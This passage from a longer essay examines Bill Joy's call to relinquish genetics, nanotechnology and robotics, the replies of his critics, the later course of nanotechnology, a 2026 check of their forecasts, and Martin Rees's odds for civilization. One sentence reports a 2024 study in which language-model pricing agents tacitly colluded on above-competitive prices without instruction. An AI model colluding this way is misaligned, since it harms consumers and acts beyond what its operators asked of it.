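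If each patient would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak will shrink once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other on average. If *R* is 3, immunity in just over two-thirds of the population is enough. Because a self-copying threat depends on each copy making more, an imperfect defence can stop it.

Joy argued more convincingly in the same interview that an attacker needs only one new virus, while the defenders must prepare for all of them, including those they have never seen. Even a vaccine for the right disease may arrive too late. These problems give the attacker a serious advantage, but they do not show that defence is hopeless.

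Joy later put money into the defences his essay had dismissed. By 2006 he had joined Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, which raised $200 million to invest in biodefence and pandemic preparation. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, recorded Joy's hope that new drugs, vaccines and rapid tests would reduce the risk. Joy still thought technology alone could not solve the problem, and wanted scientists to stop publishing the genetic sequences of dangerous germs.

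### Giving up the knowledge

Joy rejected escape and defence, and concluded that people must limit development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He knew this would offend readers. He quoted Aristotle on the natural desire to know, and agreed that open access to information was a basic value of his society. But he thought common sense required people to re-examine even that value if unlimited knowledge put everyone in clear danger of extinction.

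He supported the "if" with estimates from Leslie and from Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both estimates were personal judgements. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, summarised Joy's own warning as being that the technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Six years later, Joy told Huang that he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century, although it could make "a pretty big mess". A big enough mess might still justify relinquishment, but the essay's case for overriding the freedom of inquiry depended on the risk of extinction.

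Joy also argued that people would lose less by giving up these technologies than it might seem. He doubted that near-immortality through robotics was worth much risk, and preferred the French writer Jacques Attali's ideal of fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. He cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to live forever in a machine, but it doesn't adequately answer a patient who needs a treatment that genetic engineering might provide.

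More seriously, Joy reached his conclusion by elimination and left some possibilities out. People could allow research but restrict who uses the results, for instance by licensing laboratories or controlling equipment. He acknowledged as much when he told Salon that society would have to restrict what people do, what they can find out or what tools they can get. Only the restriction on information resembles his proposal in *Wired*, and even that could mean keeping existing knowledge secret while research continues. By 2006 he was asking mainly for limits on access. His premises support strict control of dangerous capabilities much better than they support ending research.

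### A million times faster by 2030

Much of Joy's urgency came from a forecast about computers. He had expected progress in chips to slow around 2010, when designers would reach physical limits. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace ordinary transistors, had become practical. He then predicted that by 2030 people could build machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today".

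The arithmetic is correct if computing power doubles every 18 months, the rate Castillo reported him using at Harvard. Thirty years contain 20 such periods, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. But if power doubles every two years, there are 15 doublings, and power grows only about 33,000-fold.

Joy later forecast slower progress. In 2003 he told Reiss that conventional silicon had at least a decade left, enough for a hundredfold gain, and that the trend might end around 2014. In 2006 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would cost $10 by 2020. This was also a hundredfold gain, but over 14 years, which implies a longer doubling time of about 25 months.

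Progress has fallen somewhat short of Joy's original schedule. A fast home computer in 2000 could do at most a few billion calculations a second, while the best graphics card for gamers in 2025 could do about 100 trillion. Speed therefore grew by a factor of tens of thousands, compared with about 100,000 if it had doubled every 18 months. This comparison also favors Joy, because a graphics card reaches such speeds only on certain kinds of work.

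He was more wrong about the cause. He expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative" within the decade, but it did not, and manufacturers kept improving silicon instead. Hasslacher's news had also convinced Joy that assemblers were coming, probably within 20 years. But a circuit made of molecules cannot build copies of itself, so success with molecular circuits would have been weak evidence that assemblers were coming. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described.

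Joy also inferred machine intelligence too easily from computing power. He wrote that advances in computing seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, although he had spent his career struggling with unreliable software. He told Reiss that a home computer was 25 times faster than a supercomputer of thirty years earlier, "and yet the software isn't 25 times better". His date for intelligent machines has nonetheless held up far better than his date for assemblers, since AI systems in 2026 do a lot of skilled intellectual work.

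### Inspectors as well as conscience

Joy appealed to scientists to restrain themselves voluntarily, but he also called for an inspection system like the one for biological weapons. It would be far larger and cover laboratories, factories and computer networks. He admitted that people would lose some of their privacy and freedom of action, and he expected strong resistance. The oath and the whistleblowers were supposed to help the inspectors, who could not be everywhere.

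The Biological Weapons Convention was a bad model for relinquishment because it had no inspectors. Joy also praised the American renunciation of biological weapons without mentioning the secret Soviet programme to develop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors, but they checked factories and stockpiles for particular substances. Inspectors looking for forbidden knowledge would have to read researchers' files and judge what they were thinking of doing next.

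Companies would also fear for their trade secrets, so Joy wanted new protection for intellectual property. He suggested to Salon that a company studying a dangerous virus might receive an unpublished patent, but quickly recognized that other companies would have to obey a patent they couldn't read. This reminded him of Kafka, and he said the idea might make things worse. At Harvard he said that Americans might have to amend their Constitution to distinguish speech from a weapon, once computer code could be both.

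The oath had practical problems too. Regan (2000), in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already written such a pledge for scientists, engineers and executives, which the group said 18 Nobel laureates had signed. Its organisers worried about people who kept the promise and lost their jobs, and described a fund to support institutes that would employ them. A junior engineer with a mortgage may be less able to refuse work than a Nobel laureate.

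Joy also hoped to build a habit of relinquishment, starting with nuclear weapons. He favoured abolishing them, but thought cutting the world's arsenals to 100 weapons would be considerably easier and would remove the threat of extinction. This was the essay's most concrete target, and it concerned a technology he had described as easier to control than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

In later interviews Joy relied less on inspectors. He told Reiss that scientific communities should police themselves rather than have the government do it, because centralised surveillance didn't work. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* describes two more proposals. Guilds of scientists would have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas, and businesses doing research that their peers considered risky would have to insure against catastrophe.

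Insurance could work for a harmful drug, because an insurer can estimate the damage and pay for it, but not for the end of the world. In a footnote to his essay, Joy cited David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so a rule of full liability would imply never developing nanotechnology. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he found "not a comforting thought".

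### What Joy left open

Joy never specified which research should stop. He did not want to end genetic engineering, since he thought golden rice, which was altered to contain vitamin A, was probably good if its makers took proper care. His main concern was the power to create a White Plague. But he suggested at a later talk in San Francisco that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if a therapy might save a child from incurable cancer, according to *Re: Bill Joy again*, a news report reposted on a mailing list. A funding agency could not follow both positions.

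Joy didn't list what to give up because he thought a broader agreement had to come first. If humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, he wrote, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". People would therefore have to agree on the purpose of civilization before deciding which particular experiments to give up. Joy also thought that the danger was close and that nobody could predict results in detail, which makes it even harder to see how people would choose the right experiments in time.

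Joy also did not settle who would decide. When Salon asked whether an international body or scientists should control the technology, he answered by explaining why control would be difficult. At Harvard he stopped short of proposing a governing body. He later suggested roles for scientists, insurers and guilds, but he never explained who would overrule them if they were wrong.

The most serious omission in Joy's proposal is how to deal with a country that refuses to give up the research. Joy thought an arms race in GNR might be the greatest risk of all, because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. Yet he proposed no penalty for a government that kept working and no plan for the countries that had stopped. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had at least proposed an authority designed to give other nations an early warning. If a technology needs no mines or large plants, other countries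 might see no sign of the work, and a country that had truly given up the research might also lack the knowledge to defend itself.

Joy told Salon that his own work was making computers more reliable, which he thought would help defenders more than attackers. A burglar needs to find only one house with a broken alarm, he said, whereas a homeowner needs an alarm that works. He added that the speed of personal computers was largely beyond his control, and that he had sent the essay to two leaders of Intel, the chip manufacturer. Yet he had helped design three families of processors. If one of the industry's most influential engineers felt unable to slow it down, a junior engineer acting on conscience was unlikely to succeed.

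Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, observed that the essay offered few practical measures. Joy told Reiss that including solutions would have made it less striking. He said he had published a short list of suggestions in *The Washington Post* soon afterwards and wished it had received more attention. He had also written two drafts of a follow-up book. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second was about what to do, and he held it back because he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. By 2006 he had abandoned the book.

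## How technologists and critics answered Joy

Replies to Joy began to appear within weeks, and the critics disagreed with each other almost as much as with him. Some thought the machines he feared were fantasy. Ray Kurzweil, whose book had started Joy worrying, thought they were coming and often defended Joy against the sceptics, but he rejected Joy's proposal to give up the technologies. Others accepted the danger but said no one could enforce a halt.

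### Large steps treated as small ones

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, attacked the forecasts in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", assuming that once somebody has taken the first step, the rest are easy. They found three such leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a species of robots.

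*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) answered Joy with past predictions about nuclear power that had proved wrong. In 1940, a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat and light every home, and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car. He admitted that nobody had worked out how to do any of this, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail". As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100.

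They saw nanotechnology as another case. Eric Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had simulated molecular machines on computers while working with them at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. The simulations suggested that such machines were possible in theory, but no one had a detailed plan for building them. Computer science was also about as far as ever from producing robots that could match "a 5-year-old child" in learning, language, common sense or social skills. Experts at a robotics conference in 2000 collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five.

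George Gilder, who had organised the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, was harsher. In *The American Spectator* in 2001, he and Richard Vigilante doubted that the threatening machines would ever work, and suspected that the alarm would become a new excuse for government control of industry. Whether the alarm would be used that way has no bearing on whether the machines would work. Some philosophers objected that Joy treated human minds as a kind of software, which nobody had shown them to be. This objection is a problem for anyone who hopes to move into a robot body, but a machine could still outcompete people without having a mind like theirs.

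Kurzweil argued that the sceptics misjudged timing because people expect progress to continue at its present pace, when the pace keeps rising. He told Partisan Review (2002) about a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who had said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that this was a good estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every ten years. On that assumption, a hundred years' worth of progress at the current rate would take about thirty years.

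The arithmetic is correct but rests on a doubtful assumption. There is no agreed unit for measuring progress in general, as there is for chips, where engineers can count transistors, and chemistry doesn't get easier as quickly as computers get faster. The biologist also presumably meant a hundred calendar years, with any acceleration already included.

Joy's best answer to the charge of leaping ahead is that his warning holds even if only one of his three technologies arrives. Living things already copy themselves, so the comparison with atomic cars doesn't work for engineered diseases. For such organisms, Brown and Duguid argued separately that copying always depends on surroundings, and that growth that looks unstoppable in a projection runs into limits. Thomas Malthus, for example, assumed in 1798 that population would double every 25 years if unchecked. By 2000 that would have meant eight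 doublings, or 256 times as many people, with only nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

They also argued that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and so destroys its own means of spreading. But this limit may save a species from extinction without saving most of its members. The myxoma virus, which Australia released against rabbits in 1950, killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected, and milder strains took over only after an enormous number had died. Nor would the limit deter a murderer, who would not care whether the virus lasted.

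Physics rules out some imagined dangers. In early 2003, Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, reviewed Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* for The New York Review of Books. In the novel, swarms of microscopic robots chase the hero through the open air. Dyson pointed out that air resistance slows smaller flyers more, so a robot the size of a red blood cell could fly at most a tenth of an inch per second, "barely fast enough to chase a snail". His calculation does not rule out the replicators Drexler imagined, which would drift on the wind like pollen.

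### Whether society would apply the brakes

Joy had written that people were rushing into the new century with "no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he missed the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed nuclear power to a crawl, and the early forecasts had included none of them.

Brown and Duguid thought the same thing was happening to genetically modified crops. Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and companies that had expected easy profits faced boycotts. They added the example of StarLink, a modified corn that got into grain shipments by mistake. Its maker had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions on the consequences. They quoted a supporter of the industry who had declared food biotechnology "dead".

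Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million by 2023. Europe largely kept them out, while North and South America adopted them on a huge scale. Europe's resistance worked well for shoppers in France, but it would not have worked against a technology that could endanger everyone from a single country.

The nuclear example has a similar weakness. Public opposition held back power stations, which are large and have people living nearby, but it did not prevent India, Pakistan and North Korea from testing bombs. Much of the opposition also followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Joy could reply that people learn from accidents only if they survive them, and that nobody can boycott a disease made in a secret laboratory.

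Brown and Duguid had a partial answer to the problem of secrecy. Because laboratories compete and collaborate, scientists constantly watch each other's work, which makes an accidental release easier to trace and spreads the knowledge needed to fight it. This is plausible for universities and companies, but such scrutiny would not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose scientists worked in a closed network.

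They did not expect the brakes to work by themselves, so they wanted new institutions. They saw a similar need in the early twentieth century, when Americans responded to industrial upheaval with antitrust laws and many new associations. They also feared overreaction. Malthus's forecast had helped justify cruel treatment of the English poor, and exaggerating the threat from technology might persuade people that civil liberties were a luxury.

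Joy was closer to his critics on institutions than his essay suggests. Dyson's review quotes a list of first steps from *The Washington Post*, in which Joy proposed an oath against work on weapons of mass destruction, an international body to examine new technologies in public, stricter liability backed by insurance, and international control of knowledge too dangerous to sell. Only his fifth step was to relinquish whatever people judged should never be available. Brown and Duguid allowed that Joy might help prove himself wrong, because a society that is warned can act.

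### Judging inventions in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, did not think anyone could know which inventions to give up. In his MIT Technology Review column *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), he recalled that engineers built shared computers in 1963 to split the cost of a $2 million processor. The American defence department paid for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive machines for its contractors. Both projects mattered because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. Radar began as a weapon of war and became essential to civil aviation.

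He also argued that nobody can judge an invention before it exists, because nobody can judge one even after fifty years. People still disagree about whether cars or nuclear power have been good for society on balance.

This objection would be strong against a committee that tried to rank every invention by its total effect on human welfare, but Joy needed much less than that. An engineer can know that a bridge will collapse without knowing whether the road across it would have been good for the region. Kurzweil made this point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an early 2001 debate with Dertouzos over the column, when he said that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in letting every college biology laboratory make self-copying germs.

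Ignorance of what a technology will do is also a poor argument for carrying on with it, because people who cannot foresee its effects cannot foresee that it will be safe. Dertouzos wanted people to stay alert and "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", using feelings and faith as well as reason. That may work for a car, which was his own comparison, but it is much less useful for something that can escape and multiply before anyone notices.

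In the exchange, Dertouzos added that technology is like an axe, which can build a house or cut off an enemy's head. He said the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. But even if that ratio is constant, the harm can grow as tools become more powerful. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many others as possible, a world of six billion contains 600 such people. Together they might kill a few thousand people with axes, but just one of them could kill millions with a contagious disease.

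### What a halt would cost

Kurzweil thought Joy had failed to consider the sick, and asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might one day misuse the same methods. He pointed out that most people a few centuries ago lived short lives full of disease and poverty, and that many still did. He also expected that giving up technological progress would ruin any country's economy.

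Kurzweil's question is partly unfair, because Joy never asked for a stop to all bioengineered treatments. But Joy invited it by refusing to say which research should end. Kurzweil's argument is decisive against abandoning genetics as a whole. It has little force against a narrower limit, such as refusing to make a flu virus more deadly, because few patients depend on that research.

Max More took the argument further in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and said people mourn a sudden catastrophe but hardly notice the same losses when they come one by one. On this view, anyone who delays a cure shares responsibility for the deaths it would have prevented. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might lose everything by not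 believing. Such a wager looks attractive only to someone who ignores most of what they would lose by taking it.

More's comparison can be made more exact. Over 50 million people died in 2000, out of about six billion. Suppose, very generously, that new technology would prevent every death, and that relinquishment would delay it by a year. Just under 1 per cent of the people alive would then die because of the delay. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one percentage point. A longer delay would require a larger reduction, and a permanent halt would be very hard to justify on this basis. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

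Max More did not think relinquishment would reduce the risk. He put the chance of a successful worldwide halt at practically zero, and he expected a partial one to disarm responsible people while leaving the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". If he was right, the sum above is irrelevant, because the delay would not make anyone safer.

Max More also said he would not necessarily favour giving up the technologies even if doing so improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the chance to overcome human limits above mere survival. He wanted people to absorb intelligent machines into their bodies and organisations rather than compete with them. No evidence about risk could settle this disagreement with Joy. Hans Jonas would have said that More may risk his own life for such an ideal, but not everyone else's.

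### Who could enforce it

Kurzweil argued that abandoning a broad field would only drive it underground, where work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and terrorists might end up with all the expertise. The danger is real, but "unimpeded" is an exaggeration, because an outlawed field loses its universities, suppliers, customers and open journals. The Soviet Union could run a huge illegal programme because it was a state with its own institutes and factories. A terrorist group would find it much harder to advance a science in hiding, though it might well exploit one that others had already developed.

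Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. To make the debate interesting, the organisers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position against Joy's extreme caution. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson agreed that biotechnology was as dangerous in the twenty-first century as nuclear technology had been in the twentieth, but objected to what he called censorship of scientific inquiry.

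Dyson turned to John Milton, who in 1644 had urged the English Parliament not to require a licence for printing books. Milton admitted that books could be as dangerous as the dragon's teeth of legend, which grew into armed men, but he thought the authorities should punish a book after it had done harm and never suppress it beforehand. Dyson noted that the fear of deadly and irreversible harm from books was reasonable, because Europe was then in the middle of religious wars. He wanted readers to replace the word "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

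The comparison between books and viruses fails because a virus can do more harm, and do it faster. A dangerous book does harm only if it persuades readers, and other writers can rebut it, but a released virus spreads whether or not people agree with anything. Punishing a scientist afterwards also does little good if the experiment has killed a large part of the population, and the threat of punishment won't deter anyone who is willing to die.

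Dyson himself accepted for some experiments the kind of advance ban that Milton opposed for books. He praised the biologists who paused gene splicing in the 1970s, and approved of their guidelines for forbidding the most dangerous experiments outright. He also thought the treaty against biological weapons was worth having because it gives governments legal grounds to complain. His real disagreement with Joy was over who should impose such bans, and he trusted biologists far more than he trusted an international authority.

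The law professor John McGinnis returned to the question a decade after Joy's essay, with artificial intelligence in mind. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, gave four reasons why an oath would fail:

- Many scientists would refuse to take it, because they would not share Joy's forecasts.
- Governments would not let their scientists keep it, because computing matters too much to defence.
- Industry would offer large rewards for breaking it.
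- Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous machines.

McGinnis thought a treaty would do no better. International institutions had failed to keep nuclear weapons from determined governments, although a bomb requires a large infrastructure and involves relatively few technologies. Many routes might lead to artificial intelligence, and research on it "can be done in a garage". If the United States stopped alone, less trustworthy countries would have more reason to continue. He wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI" instead, meaning systems that would not decide on their own to harm people. Panels of experts would choose the projects, much as they choose medical research. He hoped that friendly systems could stay ahead of dangerous ones and help contain them.

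Joy had no good reply to the objection about rival states. He could have answered the objection to the oath by pointing out that he wanted inspectors as well. He could also have asked how McGinnis's panels would recognise a safe project if scientists could not tell which discoveries were dangerous. McGinnis conceded that the government lacked a clear definition of friendly AI.

The claim about garages does not fit the strongest AI systems of 2026, which come from a handful of companies with enormous data centres that use a great deal of power and specialised chips. A government could find and inspect these data centres much more easily than it could find a gifted programmer. But once a company has released a finished model for anyone to download, people can copy and modify it with far less equipment, and McGinnis's worry applies again.

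### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil said he and Joy both believed that technology should progress and that people must attend to its dangers. They disagreed about how narrowly to define what people should give up. Their views were close enough that in 2005 they wrote an article together against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

Kurzweil gave two examples of "fine-grained" relinquishment. One was the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can copy themselves in nature, and the other was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own copying instructions.

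Merkle's "broadcast architecture" shows how engineers could obey such a ban. A bacterium carries a full set of genes, so a single escaped cell has all the information it needs to multiply. Merkle would leave that information out of the machine:

1. A secure central computer stores the design.
2. It broadcasts the instructions one at a time to a large number of assemblers.
3. Each assembler has only enough equipment to receive an instruction and carry it out.
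4. If the broadcast stops, so does the copying. An assembler that escapes out of range has no plan to follow.

As a further precaution, Drexler suggested building machines that would quickly stop working without some ingredient that is rare in nature. The Foresight guidelines of 2000 discouraged designs that could evolve. If a machine carried its own blueprint, they recommended encrypting it so that any copying error would scramble the blueprint and a slightly altered machine could not pass on its changes.

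These limits protect well against accidents and would cost manufacturers little, but they do nothing to stop somebody who wants a dangerous machine and builds the instructions into it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* acknowledges that less careful developers would ignore even these limits. Max More concluded that open societies should develop the technology faster, to have defences ready. Drexler had earlier made the same argument for winning the race.

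The scheme also fits biology poorly, although biology was the nearest danger. Kurzweil admitted that living cells cannot use the broadcast architecture. He hoped engineers would one day replace the DNA in cells with tiny machines that could use it, but this would not have protected anyone from germs in 2000. Drexler's idea of a rare ingredient applies to biology much better. For example, the weakened *E. coli* that biologists made for gene splicing in the 1970s could not grow without chemicals supplied in the laboratory.

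Kurzweil's argument contains a tension. To oppose broad bans, he quoted Theodore Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a single system, so people cannot discard the "bad" parts and keep the "good" ones. He agreed with Kaczynski that benefits and risks are deeply entangled, yet fine-grained relinquishment requires people to separate them. His position is consistent only if they are easier to separate in individual designs than in whole fields. That seems true of an assembler with its own blueprint. It is less clear for knowledge about how a virus spreads, which both a vaccine developer and an attacker would want.

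Besides design rules, Kurzweil called for regulators, technological "immune systems" and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in telephone conversations, and he expected balancing privacy and protection to be a profound challenge. Dertouzos accepted the same measures, including surveillance, as partial remedies. Both therefore accepted that police might have to watch people more closely so that research could continue. Max More feared that enforcing Joy's broad halt would require a dystopia, but a narrow ban that depends on catching a few secret offenders may need just as much surveillance.

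### What happened to nanotechnology

Governments did the opposite of what Joy had asked. President Clinton had proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and the American government spent about $465 million on the field in 2001. In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion more over four years. By the mid-2020s total spending under the initiative had passed $40 billion.

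Most of the money paid for new materials, electronics, medicine and instruments, and very little went towards assemblers. The 2003 law did order a study of responsible development, which was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into nature. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, found that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing could eventually do.

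Many chemists thought an assembler was impossible. Their best-known spokesman was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need to hold all the atoms around a reaction site to control a chemical reaction, and that there would be no room for so many "fat fingers". The fingers would also be "sticky", because atoms would bond to them and would not come off.

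Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do in living cells. In their exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, so a machine like that could make only the kinds of things living cells make, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would guide the reacting parts mechanically, without water or enzymes. Smalley did not believe mechanical motion could give enough control, and he accused Drexler of scaring "our children" with stories of self-copying robots.

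Neither Smalley nor Drexler could settle the dispute by argument alone. Cells prove that molecular machines can build copies of themselves, but not that a dry, programmable version would work. Smalley's objection to fingers was effective against a design that Drexler said was not his, but Drexler could not point to a working alternative. The question had also become political. If assemblers were impossible, Joy's argument did not threaten the new programme, so researchers who depended on the programme had a reason to hope that Smalley was right.

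Meanwhile, the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had opposed genetically modified crops, called in 2002 and 2003 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its main practical complaint was that companies were already selling products containing tiny particles whose health effects nobody had properly tested. After Prince Charles took an interest, British newspapers ran stories about gray goo.

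The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. In July 2004 they reported no evidence that self-copying machines were likely in the foreseeable future. They rejected a moratorium, but recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. These recommendations were consistent with Brown and Duguid's view of regulation, and they addressed a hazard that Joy had not discussed.

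In June 2004, when Drexler and Chris Phoenix published their case against free-roaming replicators, Drexler also told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo." He had wanted to warn people about a powerful technology, but the phrase gave chemists a reason to keep their distance from him and focused public attention on runaway accidents.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Enough time has passed to compare the main predictions with events.

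| Forecast | Who made it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblers within about 20 years | Joy | Nobody has built one |
| Self-copying nanotechnology in the 2020s, if not sooner | Kurzweil | No sign of it, with three years left |
| Useful nanoscale systems probably decades away | Brown and Duguid | Right about molecular machines |
| Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Joy | The intelligence has largely arrived; robots that build robots have not |
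| Machines nowhere near a five-year-old in language, learning and common sense | Brown and Duguid | Overtaken |
| No critical technologies for machine intelligence in sight | MIT Technology Review | Wrong |

The sceptics won the argument over nanotechnology. Brown and Duguid had warned that theoretical feasibility was a long way from a working machine, and decades of generous funding did not produce one. Kurzweil's general law of acceleration failed to predict this, because progress in one field did not bring progress in the others.

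Joy's critics were badly wrong about artificial intelligence. In 2008, a sceptic could still observe that no machine conversed as well as a bright toddler. AI systems now hold long conversations in many languages, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved famous problems in mathematics. They still learn very differently from a child, who needs far fewer words to learn a language, but critics can no longer reassure people by comparing machines' abilities with a child's.

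Brown and Duguid also said that artificial life would remain a metaphor until machines could, among other things, enter a debate or "engineer a cartel". AI systems now debate well. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models setting prices in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Speed turned out to matter a great deal in making machines smarter, although Dertouzos had joked that faster chips would not help because people who move their arms faster don't get any brighter. Researchers had popularised the basic method for training neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in 1986, so one of the critical technologies was already in use when Dertouzos wrote that none was in sight. The method became far more powerful once researchers had fast enough chips and enough data to train very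 large networks, though they also needed better designs.

Max More made the opposite mistake from the one he accused Joy of making. He took runaway AI seriously, but remarked that AI seemed to get further away with each advance. He declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered it an "insignificant danger" beside nanotechnology and AI. No individual is known to have released an engineered plague, so he has not been proved wrong. But biologists can now alter organisms far more cheaply and precisely than they could in 2000, while the nanotechnology that worried him more has yet to be built.

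The mixed record, which includes Dertouzos's own forecast, supports his claim that people are bad at predicting where technology is going. But it also weakens the reassurance he took from that claim. In 2000, some of the world's best-informed technologists could not tell which of Joy's three fields would move fastest, and the experts who rated the danger from robots at zero had no better grounds for their confidence than Joy had for his alarm.

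## Martin Rees's even odds for civilization, 2003

Three years after Joy's essay, Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*, titled *Our Final Hour* in the United States. The book covers many more threats than Joy did, including engineered viruses, nuclear war, asteroids and particle accelerators. In the prologue, which eCampus reprints, Rees wrote that he thought the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilization would survive to the end of the century.

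### Civilization or humanity

Many people have reported this as an even chance that humanity will die out, although Rees meant only civilization.

His publishers encouraged the mistake of applying his odds for civilization to humanity. In a lecture published in the New Statesman (2014), Rees recalled that he had called the book *Our Final Century?* and that the British publisher deleted the question mark. The edition that Tickell reviewed had the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and the publicity for *Our Final Hour* (2003) gave humanity "a mere" even chance of surviving. Yetman (2026) quoted Rees's sentence correctly, but the headline, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, applied the odds to humanity.

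Rees was partly responsible too. Right after giving the odds for civilization, he wrote that events this century might decide whether the future holds ever more complex life or "nothing but base matter". A hurried reader could easily think the fifty-fifty odds applied to that question.

### What the odds imply

If the risk of collapse is the same every year and civilization has an even chance of lasting the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, the annual risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)⁹⁷ = 0.5, so *r* is about 0.7 per cent. This is a minimum, because Rees wrote that the odds were "no better than" even.

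At a risk of 0.7 per cent a year, civilization had about an 85 per cent chance of surviving from 2003 to 2026, compared with 98 per cent at a tenth of that risk. Survival was likely in either case, so it is only slight evidence against Rees's estimate.

Rees expected the risk to grow as more people gained access to powerful technology, so on his view most of the danger lies later in the century. He also mentioned experts who put the total risk of all-out nuclear war during the Cold War as high as 50 per cent. Over 45 years that comes to about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly double the average annual risk implied by his own odds.

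The 0.7 per cent is calculated from Rees's fifty-fifty odds, which he reached by judgement rather than by estimating the chance of each hazard and combining the results. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for *The Independent*, called those odds "pretty much guesswork". When Vision asked Rees whether he was more negative or positive about the outcome, he replied that his odds showed he was "very open-minded".

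That answer makes the number sound like an admission of ignorance, but not knowing which of two things will happen doesn't make them equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about a ten-horse race shouldn't give any one horse an even chance of winning. Rees did have reasons for worrying, and his figure is about as credible as those reasons.

### Terror, error and the environment

Rees expected the worst new threats to come from individuals and small groups rather than governments. During the Cold War, only a handful of leaders could have started a nuclear war. He argued that if millions of people had that much power, one person's irrational act, or even one mistake, "could do us all in".

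A simple calculation supports Rees. If each of a million people independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Rees suspected that the world would never reach this extreme, just as nobody could build a very tall house of cards. But he thought that, perhaps within a decade, some individuals would be able to cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. He was thinking of a fanatic or misfit with the mindset of people who design computer viruses. In the following decade, no lone attacker killed as many people as the hijackers did on 11 September 2001, although Rees had predicted only that individuals would be able to do so.

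By "error" he meant accidents, such as the release of a fast-spreading germ or a devastating software fault, which he thought could happen even in well-regulated institutions. He also described a slower decline, in which no single disaster destroys civilization but disruption becomes so common that society "corrodes and regresses".

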